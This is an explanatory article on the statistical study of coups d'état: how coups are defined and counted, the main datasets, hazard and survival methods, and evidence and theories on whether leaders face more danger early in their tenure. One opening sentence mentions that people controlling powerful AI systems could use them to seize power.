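# Leader tenure, succession and the timing of coup attempts

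## What counts as a coup, and how is its timing measured?

A coup d'état is an illegal seizure of power from inside the state, in which officers, ministers or other officials use their control over parts of the government to remove its leader. This distinguishes coups from revolutions, which depend on crowds, and civil wars, which depend on rebel armies. Political scientists have studied for decades why some countries have many coups and others none. A smaller group studies whether leaders are in most danger soon after taking office, and whether an illness, a death, a named heir or a disputed election makes a coup attempt come sooner. The timing of coups now matters for AI too, because a few people inside an AI company or a government may come to control AI systems powerful enough to help them seize power.

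### Kinds of coup

Most statistical work starts from the definition that Powell and Thyne (2011) adopted in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* after comparing 14 earlier ones. They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other people inside the state to remove the sitting chief executive. Military pressure made Argentina's cabinet resign in 1959, but this was not a coup because President Frondizi stayed. Foreigners do not count as coup-makers, which excludes the Tanzanian army's removal of Idi Amin of Uganda in 1979. They may help, though, so the overthrow of Mosaddeq in Iran in 1953 counts because Iranians carried it out with CIA backing. Civilians inside the government can also be coup-makers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win over enough of the military. Powell and Thyne exclude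 plots and rumours, partly because governments invent them to justify arrests.

Powell and Thyne count an attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held power for only three days, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary, though almost all the earlier studies they compared separate success from failure in a similar way. They rejected a definition that counts a coup as successful only if the plotters install a government of their own choosing, because it is almost impossible to establish what plotters really wanted.

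Successful coups can be divided into reshuffling and regime-changing coups. A reshuffling coup replaces the leader but leaves the ruling group and its institutions in place, as in August 1985, when Nigerian officers replaced Muhammadu Buhari with another general from the same military government. A regime-changing coup also removes the ruling group. The Ethiopian officers who deposed Haile Selassie in September 1974, for example, ended the monarchy. The data appendix to *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* (2017) records 78 successful coups in autocracies between 1970 and 2006, of which 40 were reshuffling and 38 regime-changing.

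Sorting failed attempts in the same way requires guessing what would have followed. The appendix's coders look at whether the plotters were junior officers, relatives of the leader or members of his ethnic group, and they admit that some of their judgments are subjective. In April 1989 four Haitian officers kidnapped the country's ruler, Prosper Avril, and offered the presidency to another general, who refused it. The coders classify this as a failed reshuffling coup, which is a sensible reading but one that nobody can check.

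In a self-coup, the sitting leader breaks the law to keep or extend power. Alberto Fujimori, Peru's elected president, dissolved Congress in 1992, suspended the constitution and ruled by decree. Zhu (2024), in *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, counts 83 attempts by leaders to prolong their terms unconstitutionally between 1945 and 2023, of which 64 succeeded. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups. Self-coups also complicate the study of timing, because a successful one appears in the data only as a long tenure.

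Coups are one form of irregular removal, which means any loss of office against the established rules, whether by coup, revolt or similar means. Goemans (2008), in *Which Way Out?*, found that about 8% of leaders who left office in the regular way afterwards suffered exile, jail or death, compared with 80% of those removed irregularly.

### Hazard, survival and the leaders who leave first

Tenure is the time a leader has been in office. Hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given period to those who have not yet experienced it. Suppose 100 leaders take office on the same day. In the first year 20 of them fall to coups, and in the second year 8 of the remaining 80 do. The hazard is 20/100, or 20%, in year one and 8/80, or 10%, in year two. In general, if $d_t$ leaders fall in year $t$ out of $n_t$ who began it, the hazard is

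$$h_t = \frac{d_t}{n_t}$$

and the share still in office after $t$ years is the product of the yearly chances of lasting:

$$S_t = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_t)$$

Plotted against time, $S_t$ is the survival curve. Here it runs from 100% to 80% and then to 72%, which is 0.8 × 0.9.

A list of coups in which most victims were new to office is weak evidence that new leaders run a higher risk, unless we also know how many new leaders there were. Had the hazard stayed at 20%, 16 of the 80 remaining leaders would have fallen in year two, compared with 20 in year one, simply because there were fewer leaders left to overthrow.

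Some leaders are also still in office when a dataset ends, which statisticians call censoring. If a president took office on 1 January 2015 and was still there when the dataset closed at the end of that year, we know that he survived one year but not what happened next. Researchers usually count him in the denominator for year one and leave him out of the denominators for later years. Dropping him altogether would make year one look more dangerous than it was, since he got through it, while counting him as a survivor in later years would make those years look too safe.

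Leaders who die or retire are harder to account for. Suppose 10 of the 100 leaders in the earlier example die or retire in the last days of year one, after 20 others have fallen to coups. Only 70 then begin year two. If 8 of those fall to coups, the coup hazard is 8/70, or about 11%. Dividing by the 80 who avoided a coup in year one would have given 10%. Coups, death and retirement are competing risks, meaning that whichever way of losing office occurs first prevents the others from being observed.

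Coups removed 28% of the original 100 leaders within two years. If nobody had died or retired, they would have removed about 29%, calculated from the yearly chances of surviving a coup as 1 − (0.8 × 62/70). The gap is small here, but it widens as more leaders leave by other routes. The second figure assumes that the 10 who left would have faced the same coup risk as the 70 who stayed. That assumption fails if some of the 10 resigned because they saw a coup coming. Had all 10 stayed and 5 of them been overthrown in year two, the hazard would have been 13/80, or 16%, and much of the apparent fall in danger would disappear. Illness may also break the assumption, since a sick leader may be an easier target than a healthy one, or plotters may prefer to wait for the leader to die or step down.

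Counting all exits together does not solve this problem. If 13 leaders retire in year two and the 8 fall to coups, the chance of leaving office for any reason is 30% in both the first year (30 of 100) and the second (21 of 70), even though the coup hazard has dropped from 20% to 11%. Goemans points out more generally that pooling treats retirements, natural deaths and coups as products of one political process, when something that makes one more likely may have no effect on another.

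### The datasets

Measuring hazard requires lists of coup events for the numerator and lists of who was in office, and for how long, for the denominator.

Powell and Thyne compiled 2,141 candidate events from the 14 earlier lists, then checked the doubtful cases against newspapers and other historical sources. For 171 of the alleged coups they could not verify that anything had happened, and in another 167 nobody had openly challenged the leader. Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced a second list, Colpus, in *Varieties of Coups D'état*. It is more useful for distinguishing reshuffling coups from regime-changing ones because it records who the coup-makers were, what they wanted and their leaders' relationship to the ruling regime. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, also has a category for conspiracies, with 281 entries.

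Archigos is the standard source for data on leaders. *Introducing Archigos* (Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza, 2009) covered leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004, and a later version of the dataset runs to the end of 2015. According to RDocumentation, a reference site for statistical software, its 3,409 records give when and how each leader took and left office. *リーダーをめぐるデータセット*, a web column from the Japanese textbook publisher Yuhikaku, lists 1,955 regular exits (65% of the total), 184 natural deaths and 60 retirements through ill health in the original version. Death and illness together account for about 8% of the entries, which is too many to ignore when coups are also uncommon.

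REIGN, short for Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance, has one row for each month a leader was in office. One Earth Future, the foundation that published it, reported over 130,000 rows in April 2019. Monthly data are useful for studying the danger leaders face early on. If a leader takes over in November and falls in February, data organised by calendar year place the fall in year two, though the leader lasted only three months. REIGN also covers elections, which the other leader lists do not. However, *The Rulers, Elections, and Irregular Governance Dataset (Regime data)* reports that collection stopped in 2021, so REIGN misses most of the recent run of coups in Africa. Other researchers have built leader datasets for particular purposes. Milan Svolik built one on dictators, Sudduth and Curtis Bell built one on the link between how leaders enter and leave office, and Chatterton, Cojocaru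 and colleagues (2025), in *Codebook*, cover leaders as far back as 1789.

Findings about coup timing can depend on whether a researcher counts attempts or removals. Jerry Rawlings seized power in Ghana in 1981 and then, as Zhu recounts, suppressed three further coup attempts, which would all appear in a study of attempts but not in a study of removals. The removal hazard is roughly the hazard of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, and either can change without the other. Suppose insiders attempt coups against 10% of leaders in each of the first two years, but 60% of attempts succeed in the first year and 30% in the second. Removals would fall from 6% to 3% of leaders, and a researcher with data only on removals might wrongly conclude that attempts had become less common.

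Coup attempts are a better measure than successful coups of when insiders decide to act, but the data on them are less reliable. A change of president is hard to miss, whereas the only source for a failed coup may be the government that claims to have stopped it. *Terrorism and the Fate of Dictators* marks an attempt as possibly staged when the leader is the only source for it and opponents accuse him of arranging it to get rid of rivals. Attempts are also not a random sample of the occasions when insiders wanted the leader gone, because people who expect to fail mostly do not try.

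### How common coups are

The lists disagree on totals more than on the odds of success.

| List | Period | Attempts | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne, as published | 1950–2010 | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Powell and Thyne, updated | 1950–2023 | 491 | 245 | 49.9% |
| Colpus | 1946–October 2025 | 601 | 299 | 49.8% |
| Cline Center, without conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |

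The Colpus figures come from *Madagascar Military Power Grab Highlights Africa's Coup Problem Beyond the Sahel* (Deccan Chronicle, 2025), written by the leader of the project's research team. Success rates vary widely around the average. About 85% of coups succeed when nobody threatens force, usually because the security forces are united behind their senior command, compared with fewer than 40% when the fighting kills more than 1,000 people.

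In late 2025 soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau and tried but failed to do so in Benin, as allAfrica's *Coup Contagion?* (2025) recounts. On 28–29 August 2026 part of Niger's army attacked the presidential palace, the state television station and an air base, which Janes' *Attempted coup in Niger very likely expands division between army and government* (2026) treats as a coup attempt. Powell and Thyne provisionally added Niger to their count on 29 August, with the outcome still to be coded. These four events would bring their total to 495 attempts and 247 successes, not counting any events from 2024 or earlier in 2025. The total is provisional because Powell and Thyne have announced substantial revisions, but it is consistent with the figure of more than 490 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026).

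Observers can disagree even about a recent, well-documented case. Madagascar's constitutional court declared the presidency vacant and transferred power to the colonel whose troops had switched sides. The Institute for Security Studies, an African research organisation, reports that this ruling led the southern African regional bloc not to suspend the country, while the African Union suspended it because it considered the change of government unconstitutional.

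Coup attempts are rare relative to the number of years in which one could have happened. The 491 attempts through 2023 are spread across more than 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), or about one attempt for every 25 country-years. The rate for successful coups is about 2% per country-year. That is a reasonable working estimate, although the risk is very uneven. Bolivia alone had 23 of the attempts, and attempts have become less frequent since their peak in the mid-1960s.

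Suppose some circumstance, such as a leader's first year, multiplies that risk by four, from 2% to 8% a year. This would be a very large effect by the standards of social science, but about 92% of such years would still pass without a successful coup. Most coups could also still happen in other years. If 100 of every 1,000 leader-years carry the 8% risk and the other 900 carry the 2% risk, we would expect 8 coups in the dangerous years and 18 in the ordinary ones. Someone who predicted a coup in every dangerous year would be wrong 92 times and miss more than two-thirds of the coups.

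## Are coups more likely early in a leader's tenure?

Political scientists have repeatedly found that leaders are more likely to lose office soon after taking it than later on. Coups probably follow the same pattern, but the evidence is thinner because most tests either combine coups with other ways of losing office or count only successful coups. The main estimates also seem to differ on how quickly coup risk falls, or whether it falls much.

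### Loss of office in general

In *Of Time and Power* (1991), an early application of survival analysis to political leaders around the world, Henry Bienen and Nicolas van de Walle found that the risk of losing power fell the longer a leader had held it. Their central result concerned loss of power in general, so it is only indirect evidence about coups. The pattern could arise because new leaders face more coups, but it would also appear if many new leaders were caretakers who handed over peacefully after a few months.

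*Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) presents a model in which some dictators gather so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten a coup. For *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), Milan Svolik compiled data on dictators who served between 1946 and 2008, counting as a dictatorship any country that did not choose its legislature and executive in free and competitive elections. According to the summary of his results in *Dictators Who Dominate* (McGovern 2016), roughly two thirds of the dictators lost power by unconstitutional means, and regime insiders overthrew more than two thirds of those. Half of all the dictators lasted no more than three and a half years, while about one in ten stayed in power for 20 years or longer.

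Svolik also found that the way dictators fall changes with time. Coups accounted for 78% of those who lost power after one to five years, 74% after six to ten years, 52% after 11 to 15 years and only 12% after 25 to 30 years. These are shares of exits and not hazards. The share would drop even if the risk of a coup never changed, simply because old rulers start to die in office. To get the hazard of a coup, we have to multiply the share by the hazard of leaving office at all:

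$$\text{coup hazard} = \text{hazard of any exit} \times \text{share of exits that are coups}$$

McGovern plots the hazard of any exit in Svolik's data and finds that it declines after the first few years. Coups' share of exits also fell by a third, from 78% in years 1–5 to 52% in years 11–15, so the coup hazard would have fallen by a third even if exits had stayed equally common. Within the first decade, that share hardly changed, so almost all of the early fall in the coup hazard must come from dictators becoming less likely to leave office by any route.

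Svolik's figures are not fully consistent. If two thirds of dictators left unconstitutionally and insiders overthrew a little more than two thirds of those, coups ended about 45% of tenures, well below 78% or 74%. Those percentages may be higher partly because they start at one year and so leave out very short tenures, many of which probably ended in a peaceful handover. Svolik may also have excluded some kinds of exit from them. In either case, the direction of the change is clear, though its exact size is uncertain.

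In McGovern's sample, a new dictator was roughly three times as likely to lose office in the first year as in an average later year. She followed 149 dictators who took office in 1990 or later until 2014. Within a year, 40 of them (27%) had lost power. Going by the average tenures she reports, the other 109 served a total of about 800 more years after their first, and 75 of them lost power in that time, or about 9% a year. McGovern leaves the 40 out of her main analysis, partly because they may never have established themselves in power. That is reasonable for studying whether purges help dictators to last, but it removes the period when the danger is greatest.

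She also finds that the hazard rises again around year 14. Ill health and natural death explain most of this rise. They caused four of the seven exits among dictators who had lasted at least 14 years, compared with four of the 106 exits among the rest.

### Separating regular and irregular removals

*Political Loyalty and Leader Health* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2018) covers 1,473 leaders of democracies and autocracies, including 1,005 who retired or were removed under the established rules and 186 who lost office irregularly. The study is mainly about illness, but its model also estimates how the risk of losing office in each of these ways changes with time in office.

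One five-step scale classifies countries by the size of the winning coalition, meaning the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. It runs from 0 for the narrowest autocracies to 1 for the broadest democracies. Irregular removal ends 46% of tenures at the bottom of the scale and fewer than 1% at the top.

For each kind of removal they fit a Weibull model, a standard way of describing a hazard that rises or falls steadily over time:

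$$h(t) = p\lambda t^{p-1}$$

Here $t$ is time in office, $\lambda$ sets the overall level of danger and $p$ sets the shape. If $p$ is 1, the hazard is constant. If $p$ is below 1, it falls. We can compare year ten with year one without knowing $\lambda$, because it cancels out:

$$\frac{h(10)}{h(1)} = 10^{p-1}$$

For leaders with the smallest coalitions, $p$ is about 0.37 for regular removal and 0.91 for irregular removal. By year ten, the hazard of regular removal has therefore fallen to $10^{-0.63}$, or 23%, of its year-one level, while the hazard of irregular removal has fallen only to $10^{-0.09}$, or 82%.

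Rulers of the narrowest autocracies quickly become safer from removal within the rules, such as a ruling committee voting to replace its chairman, but they remain almost as exposed to coups and revolts in year ten as they were in year one. When Bueno de Mesquita and Smith combine the two kinds of removal, the hazard falls by about two thirds over the same period. Someone who saw only that figure might conclude that coups had become much rarer.

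In an appendix, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith repeat the combined analysis with a different measure of democracy, excluding leaders in their last permitted term, and with a different statistical model. The combined hazard still changes over time much more in autocracies than in democracies. These checks all concern the combined hazard, so they do not test whether the flat line for irregular removal is reliable.

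### Why the estimates disagree

Chance could account for some of the gap with Svolik. There were only 186 irregular removals, so the 95% confidence interval for the shape parameter is wide, from about 0.79 to 1.06. This means that the hazard in year ten could be anywhere from 38% lower than in year one to 14% higher. For regular removal the range is much narrower, from 73% to 79% lower. There is therefore strong evidence that regular removal becomes rarer, but only weak evidence that irregular removal does not.

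The figure of 18% also applies only to the lowest step of the coalition scale, which contains 310 of the 3,167 leaders whom Bueno de Mesquita and Smith classify. In their model the shape of the hazard varies with coalition size, so we can calculate the change for the other steps too:

| Coalition size | Leaders at this step | Shape for irregular removal | Change in hazard from year 1 to year 10 |
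|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 310 | 0.91 | −18% |
| 0.25 | 629 | 0.78 | −39% |
| 0.5 | 441 | 0.67 | −53% |
| 0.75 | 1,047 | 0.58 | −62% |

Svolik's dictators led many kinds of regime, including one-party states and countries with rigged elections, and many of them probably belong at a coalition size of 0.25 or 0.5. The model implies a fall of 39% to 53% for those leaders, which is much closer to Svolik's results. These intermediate figures partly reflect an assumption that the logarithm of the shape parameter changes linearly with coalition size, but they barely change when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith drop the broadest democracies from the sample.

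Their irregular removals also include leaders whom protesters or rebels drove out and leaders who lost a military power struggle that stopped short of a coup, whereas Svolik's percentages are for coups alone.

Suppose that irregular removals in year one consist of 60 coups and 40 revolts or similar events. If coups halved to 30 by year ten while the other removals rose to 52, the total would fall by only 18%, from 100 to 82. A rise in revolts against long-serving rulers is plausible. Mass movements overthrew the Shah of Iran in 1979 and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines in 1986, both after at least 20 years in power. But such a rise is a guess until someone estimates the hazards of coups and other irregular removals separately for the same leaders.

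The studies also differ in what they control for. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith adjust for national income, economic growth, population and the size of the selectorate, which is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader. The raw curve from Svolik's data is not adjusted for any of these, and a raw curve can fall even if no individual leader becomes safer.

Suppose 100 leaders take office, half in fragile countries where the chance of a coup is 30% every year and half in stable countries where it is 5%. The average hazard is 17.5% in year one. By year ten, only about two leaders in fragile countries and 32 in stable ones remain, and the average hazard has dropped to 6.5%. A model that distinguished fragile countries from stable ones would correctly estimate a constant hazard within each group.

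Selectorate size makes a large difference of this kind. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith estimate that, other things being equal, leaders with the largest selectorates face a hazard of irregular removal about 80% lower than leaders with the smallest. Adjusting for selectorate size could therefore flatten the curve considerably. The raw curve is more useful for guessing the prospects of a new leader we know little about, while the adjusted one comes closer to measuring the effect of time itself.

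They also hold age constant, and estimate that being ten years older raises the hazard of irregular removal by about 60%. The 18% fall therefore compares a leader in year one with someone of the same age in year ten, but real leaders get older in the meantime. Allowing for nine years of ageing turns the fall into a rise of about a quarter for leaders with the smallest coalitions. At a coalition size of 0.5, it shrinks the fall from 53% to about 30%. The raw curve from Svolik's data already includes the effect of ageing, so the gap between the studies widens when both include it.

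Resignations under threat of a coup may also distort the estimates, since the data may record them as regular exits. In narrow autocracies, regular exits are far more common early in a tenure than later, so this would understate the risk of a coup more in the first years than in the tenth.

In most autocracies, the coup hazard probably falls during a leader's first decade. The fall could be slight or more than half, and the narrowest autocracies, such as juntas and some monarchies, may be an exception. A much better test would estimate the hazards of coups and revolts separately for the same set of leaders and report the results with and without the adjustments.

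### Evidence from coup attempts

The estimates so far count removals rather than attempts, though attempts would show more directly when insiders decide to act. Several large studies use attempts, but most of them are about which countries have coups and include little on how long the leader has served.

Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, tested whether leaders can prevent coup attempts, or make them fail, through "coup-proofing", for example by setting up rival armed forces that find it hard to plot together, or by giving the army more money and equipment. Generous funding should make soldiers less willing to attempt a coup, but it also makes them more capable of carrying one out. These hypotheses concern the army and would apply however long the leader had been in office.

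*When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) is the broadest search for predictors of coups. It tests 66 possible causes, drawn from 42 earlier studies, on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011. The data contain 465 coup attempts, about half of them successful.

Their method, extreme bounds analysis, checks whether a result depends on which other variables the researcher includes. They began with seven standard variables that had each appeared in at least a dozen studies. They then combined each of the other 59 with every possible set of up to three of the rest. This comes to about 32,000 regressions per variable and more than three million in total. They called a variable robust if at least 90% of the distribution of its estimated effects lay on the same side of zero.

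When Gassebner and colleagues compared countries within the same region, only eight of the 59 additional variables passed their robustness test. Government crises, purges, strikes and repression were associated with more coup attempts, and secure property rights and democratic neighbours with fewer. Among the standard variables, slow economic growth and previous coups were robust, but national income and democracy were not. Coup-proofing and other characteristics of the military also failed, despite the attention that Powell and others had given them. Gassebner and colleagues warn that the test is very demanding and that failing it does not show that a variable is irrelevant.

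Leader tenure is neither one of the seven standard variables nor among the robust results they discuss. The closest variable is the number of months since the country's last coup. For a ruler who took power in that coup, this equals time in office. For a president elected 20 years after the last coup, it exceeds time in office by 20 years. A country that had a coup last year is at higher risk of another and often has a new leader, so a study that includes only one of these factors may attribute the other's effect to it. Regime durability also passed in some of their tests, but it measures the age of the political system, which may outlast many leaders.

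More recent work has not filled the gap. Leader tenure is not among the four leading predictors in LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a student project that covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. Those predictors are military influence in government, a coup in the past five years, judicial constraints on the executive and electoral democracy. Military influence was more than six times as important as the next variable, and a recent coup added about ten percentage points to the predicted risk.

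These studies don't establish whether coup attempts peak early in a leader's tenure. To test this, a researcher would need to include tenure and time since the last coup in the same model, using data on individual leaders.

### First months or first year?

The risk of losing office by any means is highest in a leader's first year. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that leaders with small coalitions are more likely than other leaders to lose office in their first year, but those who survive it are more likely to still be in power after ten years. Median tenure is 1.3 years at a coalition size of 0.25.

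It is less clear whether coups in particular peak in the first few months, later in the first year or in the second year. The Weibull model cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities, because its hazard is always highest at the moment of taking office when the shape parameter is below 1. If plotters typically needed six months to organise, the model could not show the delay. The smoothed curves that McGovern plots have a similar weakness, because smoothing blends the first months with the period that follows.

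Coups sometimes come very early in a leader's tenure. Elections in Fiji in April 1987 replaced a government led by indigenous politicians, and a coup followed in May. Gassebner and colleagues find that 14% of coup attempts happen in a country that has already had one that calendar year. Some of these are second attempts against the same leader, and others target someone who has just taken over.

A short tenure can also be misleading. Thailand's army seized power on 22 May 2014, when the acting prime minister had been in office for 15 days. He had taken over after a court removed Yingluck Shinawatra, who had governed since 2011, and the political crisis behind the coup had begun months earlier. The coup falls in the first month of a tenure if a dataset counts the acting prime minister as a new leader, but in Yingluck's third year if it ignores caretakers. A few cases like this could create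 an apparent peak in the first weeks, even if plotters ignored how long the leader had been in office.

### How much does tenure help forecasters?

If new leaders face more danger, a leader's time in office should help predict coups. One Earth Future's REIGN, a monthly dataset of leaders and elections, made tenure easy to include in forecasting models. Curtis Bell, who created REIGN, also started CoupCast at the same foundation to forecast coups with machine learning. CoupCast moved to the University of Central Florida in December 2021. Its published estimates run to August 2021, and its contributors later worked towards a relaunch in spring 2025. Predictive Heuristics combined REIGN with data on ethnic groups, political institutions and economic development. It trained its model on data from 1960 to 2018, then used 2019 data to estimate each country's risk of a coup in 2020.

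The best way to measure tenure's value in forecasting coups would be to run the same model with and without it and compare the two versions' out-of-sample accuracy, meaning how well they predict events that were not used to build them. CoupCast's account of its own history gives no accuracy figures, so its use of leader data is not evidence that tenure improves a forecast.

In McGovern's sample, dictators' first years made up about 14% of their total time in office but contained 40 of the 115 exits, or 35%. Predicting an exit for every dictator in his first year, based on tenure alone, would therefore have caught about a third of the exits. By a rough calculation, this rule scores about 0.61 on the usual scale for judging such predictions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

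That is a modest improvement on guessing, and tenure would probably add less to a real coup forecast. The calculation covers every kind of exit, not just coups, and it uses the same leaders to derive the rule and to test it. Tenure also overlaps with predictors forecasters already include, especially recent coups and political crises.

Even a good model is difficult to test, because there are so few events. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) combined several models to forecast irregular changes of leader between April and September 2014. Its monthly data covered up to 168 countries but included only 45 such changes between March 2001 and March 2014. At that rate, we would expect fewer than two worldwide in any six-month period. The five countries forecast to be most at risk were Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. Thailand had a coup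 in May, which was an impressive success for the forecast, but we cannot tell from one or two events whether a forecasting method is reliable, let alone how much a single variable such as tenure contributed.

The LSE students' risk scores are better for ranking countries than for estimating probabilities. The students describe Haiti's 2024 score of about 0.3 as relatively low, but a 30% chance of a coup attempt within a year would be more than seven times the historical average of about 4%. They conclude that a model can identify the conditions that make coups more likely but cannot predict exactly when one will happen.

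## Why might a leader become safer with time?

A leader who has lasted ten years may have become harder to overthrow. Or he may have been hard to overthrow from the start, while weaker leaders who took power at the same time have already fallen. In both cases the average risk of being overthrown falls with tenure, but time in office protects leaders only in the first. It could do this by taking away insiders' means of removing them or their wish to do so.

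### Gathering power in secret

Svolik starts from a bargain between a dictator and his allies. Few dictators control enough soldiers, officials and money to govern alone, so they share power and its rewards. No court can enforce the bargain, because the people who made it are the highest authority in the country. If the dictator breaks it, for example by putting his own men in charge of the secret police, his allies' only remedy is to threaten a coup.

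Allies have good reasons to hesitate before carrying out that threat. A coup may fail, and its participants can then expect prison or worse. Allies also see only part of what the dictator does, so they will miss some real power grabs. A new appointment may be routine or a grab for power, and smaller payments to allies may mean that the dictator is keeping more for himself or that the government has less to share.

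Each power grab that a dictator survives makes a later coup less likely to succeed. Svolik calls a dictatorship "contested" while the dictator's allies can still make a credible threat against the dictator, and "established" once they no longer can.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could lower the hazard. Suppose a dictator makes one grab for power a year, and his allies notice 60% of these grabs and respond to each one they notice with a coup attempt. A coup has a 60% chance of success at first, and each grab he survives lowers that chance by ten percentage points. Once it reaches 30%, the allies decide that a coup is no longer worth the risk.

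| Year | Chance that a coup would succeed | Chance of an attempt | Chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 30% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| 4 onwards | 30% | 0% | 0% |

About 34% of these dictators become established (0.64 × 0.70 × 0.76). They survive by luck, because their allies miss their power grabs or the coups fail, and they were no stronger than the others when they took office. Removals become rarer every year, but coup attempts stay equally common for three years and then stop, so a researcher who counted only attempts would see no sign of protection until year four.

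In *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, Boix and Svolik describe more exactly how extra power protects a ruler. In their model, a government needs a share $\kappa$ of the country's political power to survive. The ruler holds a share $\lambda$ himself and recruits allies who hold the remaining $\kappa - \lambda$.

Suppose that $\kappa$ is 60%. A ruler who holds 20% needs allies with another 40%, which leaves 40% outside the coalition. If all the outsiders back a challenger, he still needs another 20%, or half of the ruler's allies. A ruler who holds 35% needs allies with only 25%, and the challenger must now win over four fifths of them. In general, the share of allies who must defect is

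$$\rho^* = \frac{2\kappa - 1}{\kappa - \lambda}$$

When the ruler reaches 40%, the challenger needs every ally. Above 40%, nobody can form a government without the ruler, though he cannot yet govern alone.

Allies also have to guess what the others will do. Boix and Svolik assume that each ally privately learns the challenger's reward, $\theta$, with a slight error. Loyal allies receive $b$ if the ruler survives and nothing if he falls. Rebels receive $\theta$ even if the rebellion fails, perhaps as the challenger's deputy in exile, but in that case they also suffer a punishment $r$.

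Consider an ally who is exactly undecided. She has no idea whether the others have heard better or worse offers than she has, so she treats every level of support for the rebellion as equally likely. It fails if the share of allies who join is below $\rho^*$, so in her view the chance of failure is also $\rho^*$. Loyalty is then worth $\rho^* b$ on average and rebellion is worth $\theta - \rho^* r$. The two are equal when

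$$\theta = \rho^*(b + r)$$

If $b$ and $r$ are both 1, a challenger has to offer more than 1 to endanger the ruler who holds 20% of power, and more than 1.6 to endanger the ruler who holds 35%.

Joseph Stalin is a good example of this gradual accumulation. *And Then There Was One!* (2012), a chapter of Svolik's book on authoritarian rule, describes how Stalin started as an obscure figure among better-known revolutionaries, defeated his rivals one after another, and brought the main Soviet institutions under his personal control.

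Secrecy is probably not the whole explanation, because allies can hardly miss the arrest of a prominent colleague or the creation of a new paramilitary force. They may tolerate these moves because they are too weak to resist at the time, or because each hopes somebody else will take the risk.

A ruler can also stay in power for a long time without escaping his allies' control. Boix and Svolik argue that regular meetings of a politburo, ruling council or legislature let allies check what the ruler is doing, so they are less likely to rebel over a false suspicion. In their data, leaders with such institutions last longer and are less vulnerable to economic downturns. Svolik's established dictator, by contrast, is safer because his allies are less able to act against him.

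### Supporters who fear being dropped

Selectorate theory is more about whether insiders want a coup. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, describe a country by the size of its selectorate, $S$, and of its winning coalition, $W$. A supporter thinking of switching to a challenger has to consider both what the challenger offers today and whether the challenger will still want her in the coalition once he is in power.

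The challenger needs only $W$ people out of the $S$ who could fill the places. If he has no particular reason to prefer anyone, each person's chance of a lasting place in his coalition is $W/S$. Call the chance that the incumbent keeps a current supporter $k$, and the value of a lasting place $V$. If the incumbent pays $x$ this year and the challenger offers $y$, the supporter stays loyal when

$$x + kV \geq y + \frac{W}{S}V$$

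which we can rearrange as

$$x \geq y - \left(k - \frac{W}{S}\right)V$$

The incumbent's advantage is therefore $(k - W/S)V$. This is how much less than the challenger he can pay without losing the supporter.

Suppose that the selectorate has 1,000 members, the coalition has 50, and a lasting place is worth 100. The challenger would keep a supporter with a probability of 5%. An incumbent whose supporters are 95% sure of keeping their places has an advantage of 90, so a challenger would have to offer each of them 90 more than he does. If they are only 30% sure, the advantage is 25. If a new leader is just as likely as the challenger to replace everyone, it is zero. (These figures are for a healthy leader, since a place in the coalition is worth less if he may soon die.)

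A new leader cannot solve this problem just by promising to keep everyone. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that leaders are always tempted to deny what they owe past supporters, so an absolute ruler can recruit only limited support because no third party can make him keep his word.

The original selectorate theory assumed that a new leader learns immediately which supporters he likes and trusts, and reshuffles his coalition at once. The dangerous period would then end almost as soon as it began. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita (2024), in *Political Life Cycles*, think this learning takes longer because both sides hide their views. The leader tells all his supporters that he values them until he replaces them, and they try to please him. In the paper's model, the leader has a fixed chance in each period of recognising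 a supporter he does not want, whom he then replaces.

Suppose the leader would like to keep half of his original supporters and has a 30% chance each year of recognising each of the others. A supporter who has lasted $t$ years can work out the probability that she is one of those he wants:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7^t}$$

This rises from 50% at the start to 59% after one year, 86% after five and 97% after ten. Her chance of losing her place in the coming year falls from 15% at the start to about 4% after five years. She becomes more loyal even if the leader pays her no more than before, because she has more to lose if he falls.

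New leaders sometimes turn on the people who helped them to power. Melnick and colleagues point out that Fidel Castro replaced two of the 21 ministers in his first cabinet before the end of 1959 and four more in 1960. They also cite Kim Jong-un of North Korea, who removed his uncle Jang Song-thaek, who had been instrumental in his rise.

Melnick and colleagues also test whether leaders take advantage of this growing loyalty, and find that, for a given coalition size, leaders provide fewer benefits overall the longer they are in power. Leaders especially cut public goods and political freedoms, while private rewards such as opportunities for corruption become a larger share of the benefits. The effects are small compared with the differences between democracies and autocracies. The results fit the theory but are only indirect evidence on coups. A leader might also provide less because he has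 gained control of the army, which would weaken his supporters without making them more loyal.

The theory also implies that time should help leaders with small coalitions the most. If the coalition in the first example had 500 members instead of 50, each supporter would have a 50% chance of keeping their place under a challenger, and even a leader whose supporters were 95% sure of their places would have an advantage of only 45 percentage points.

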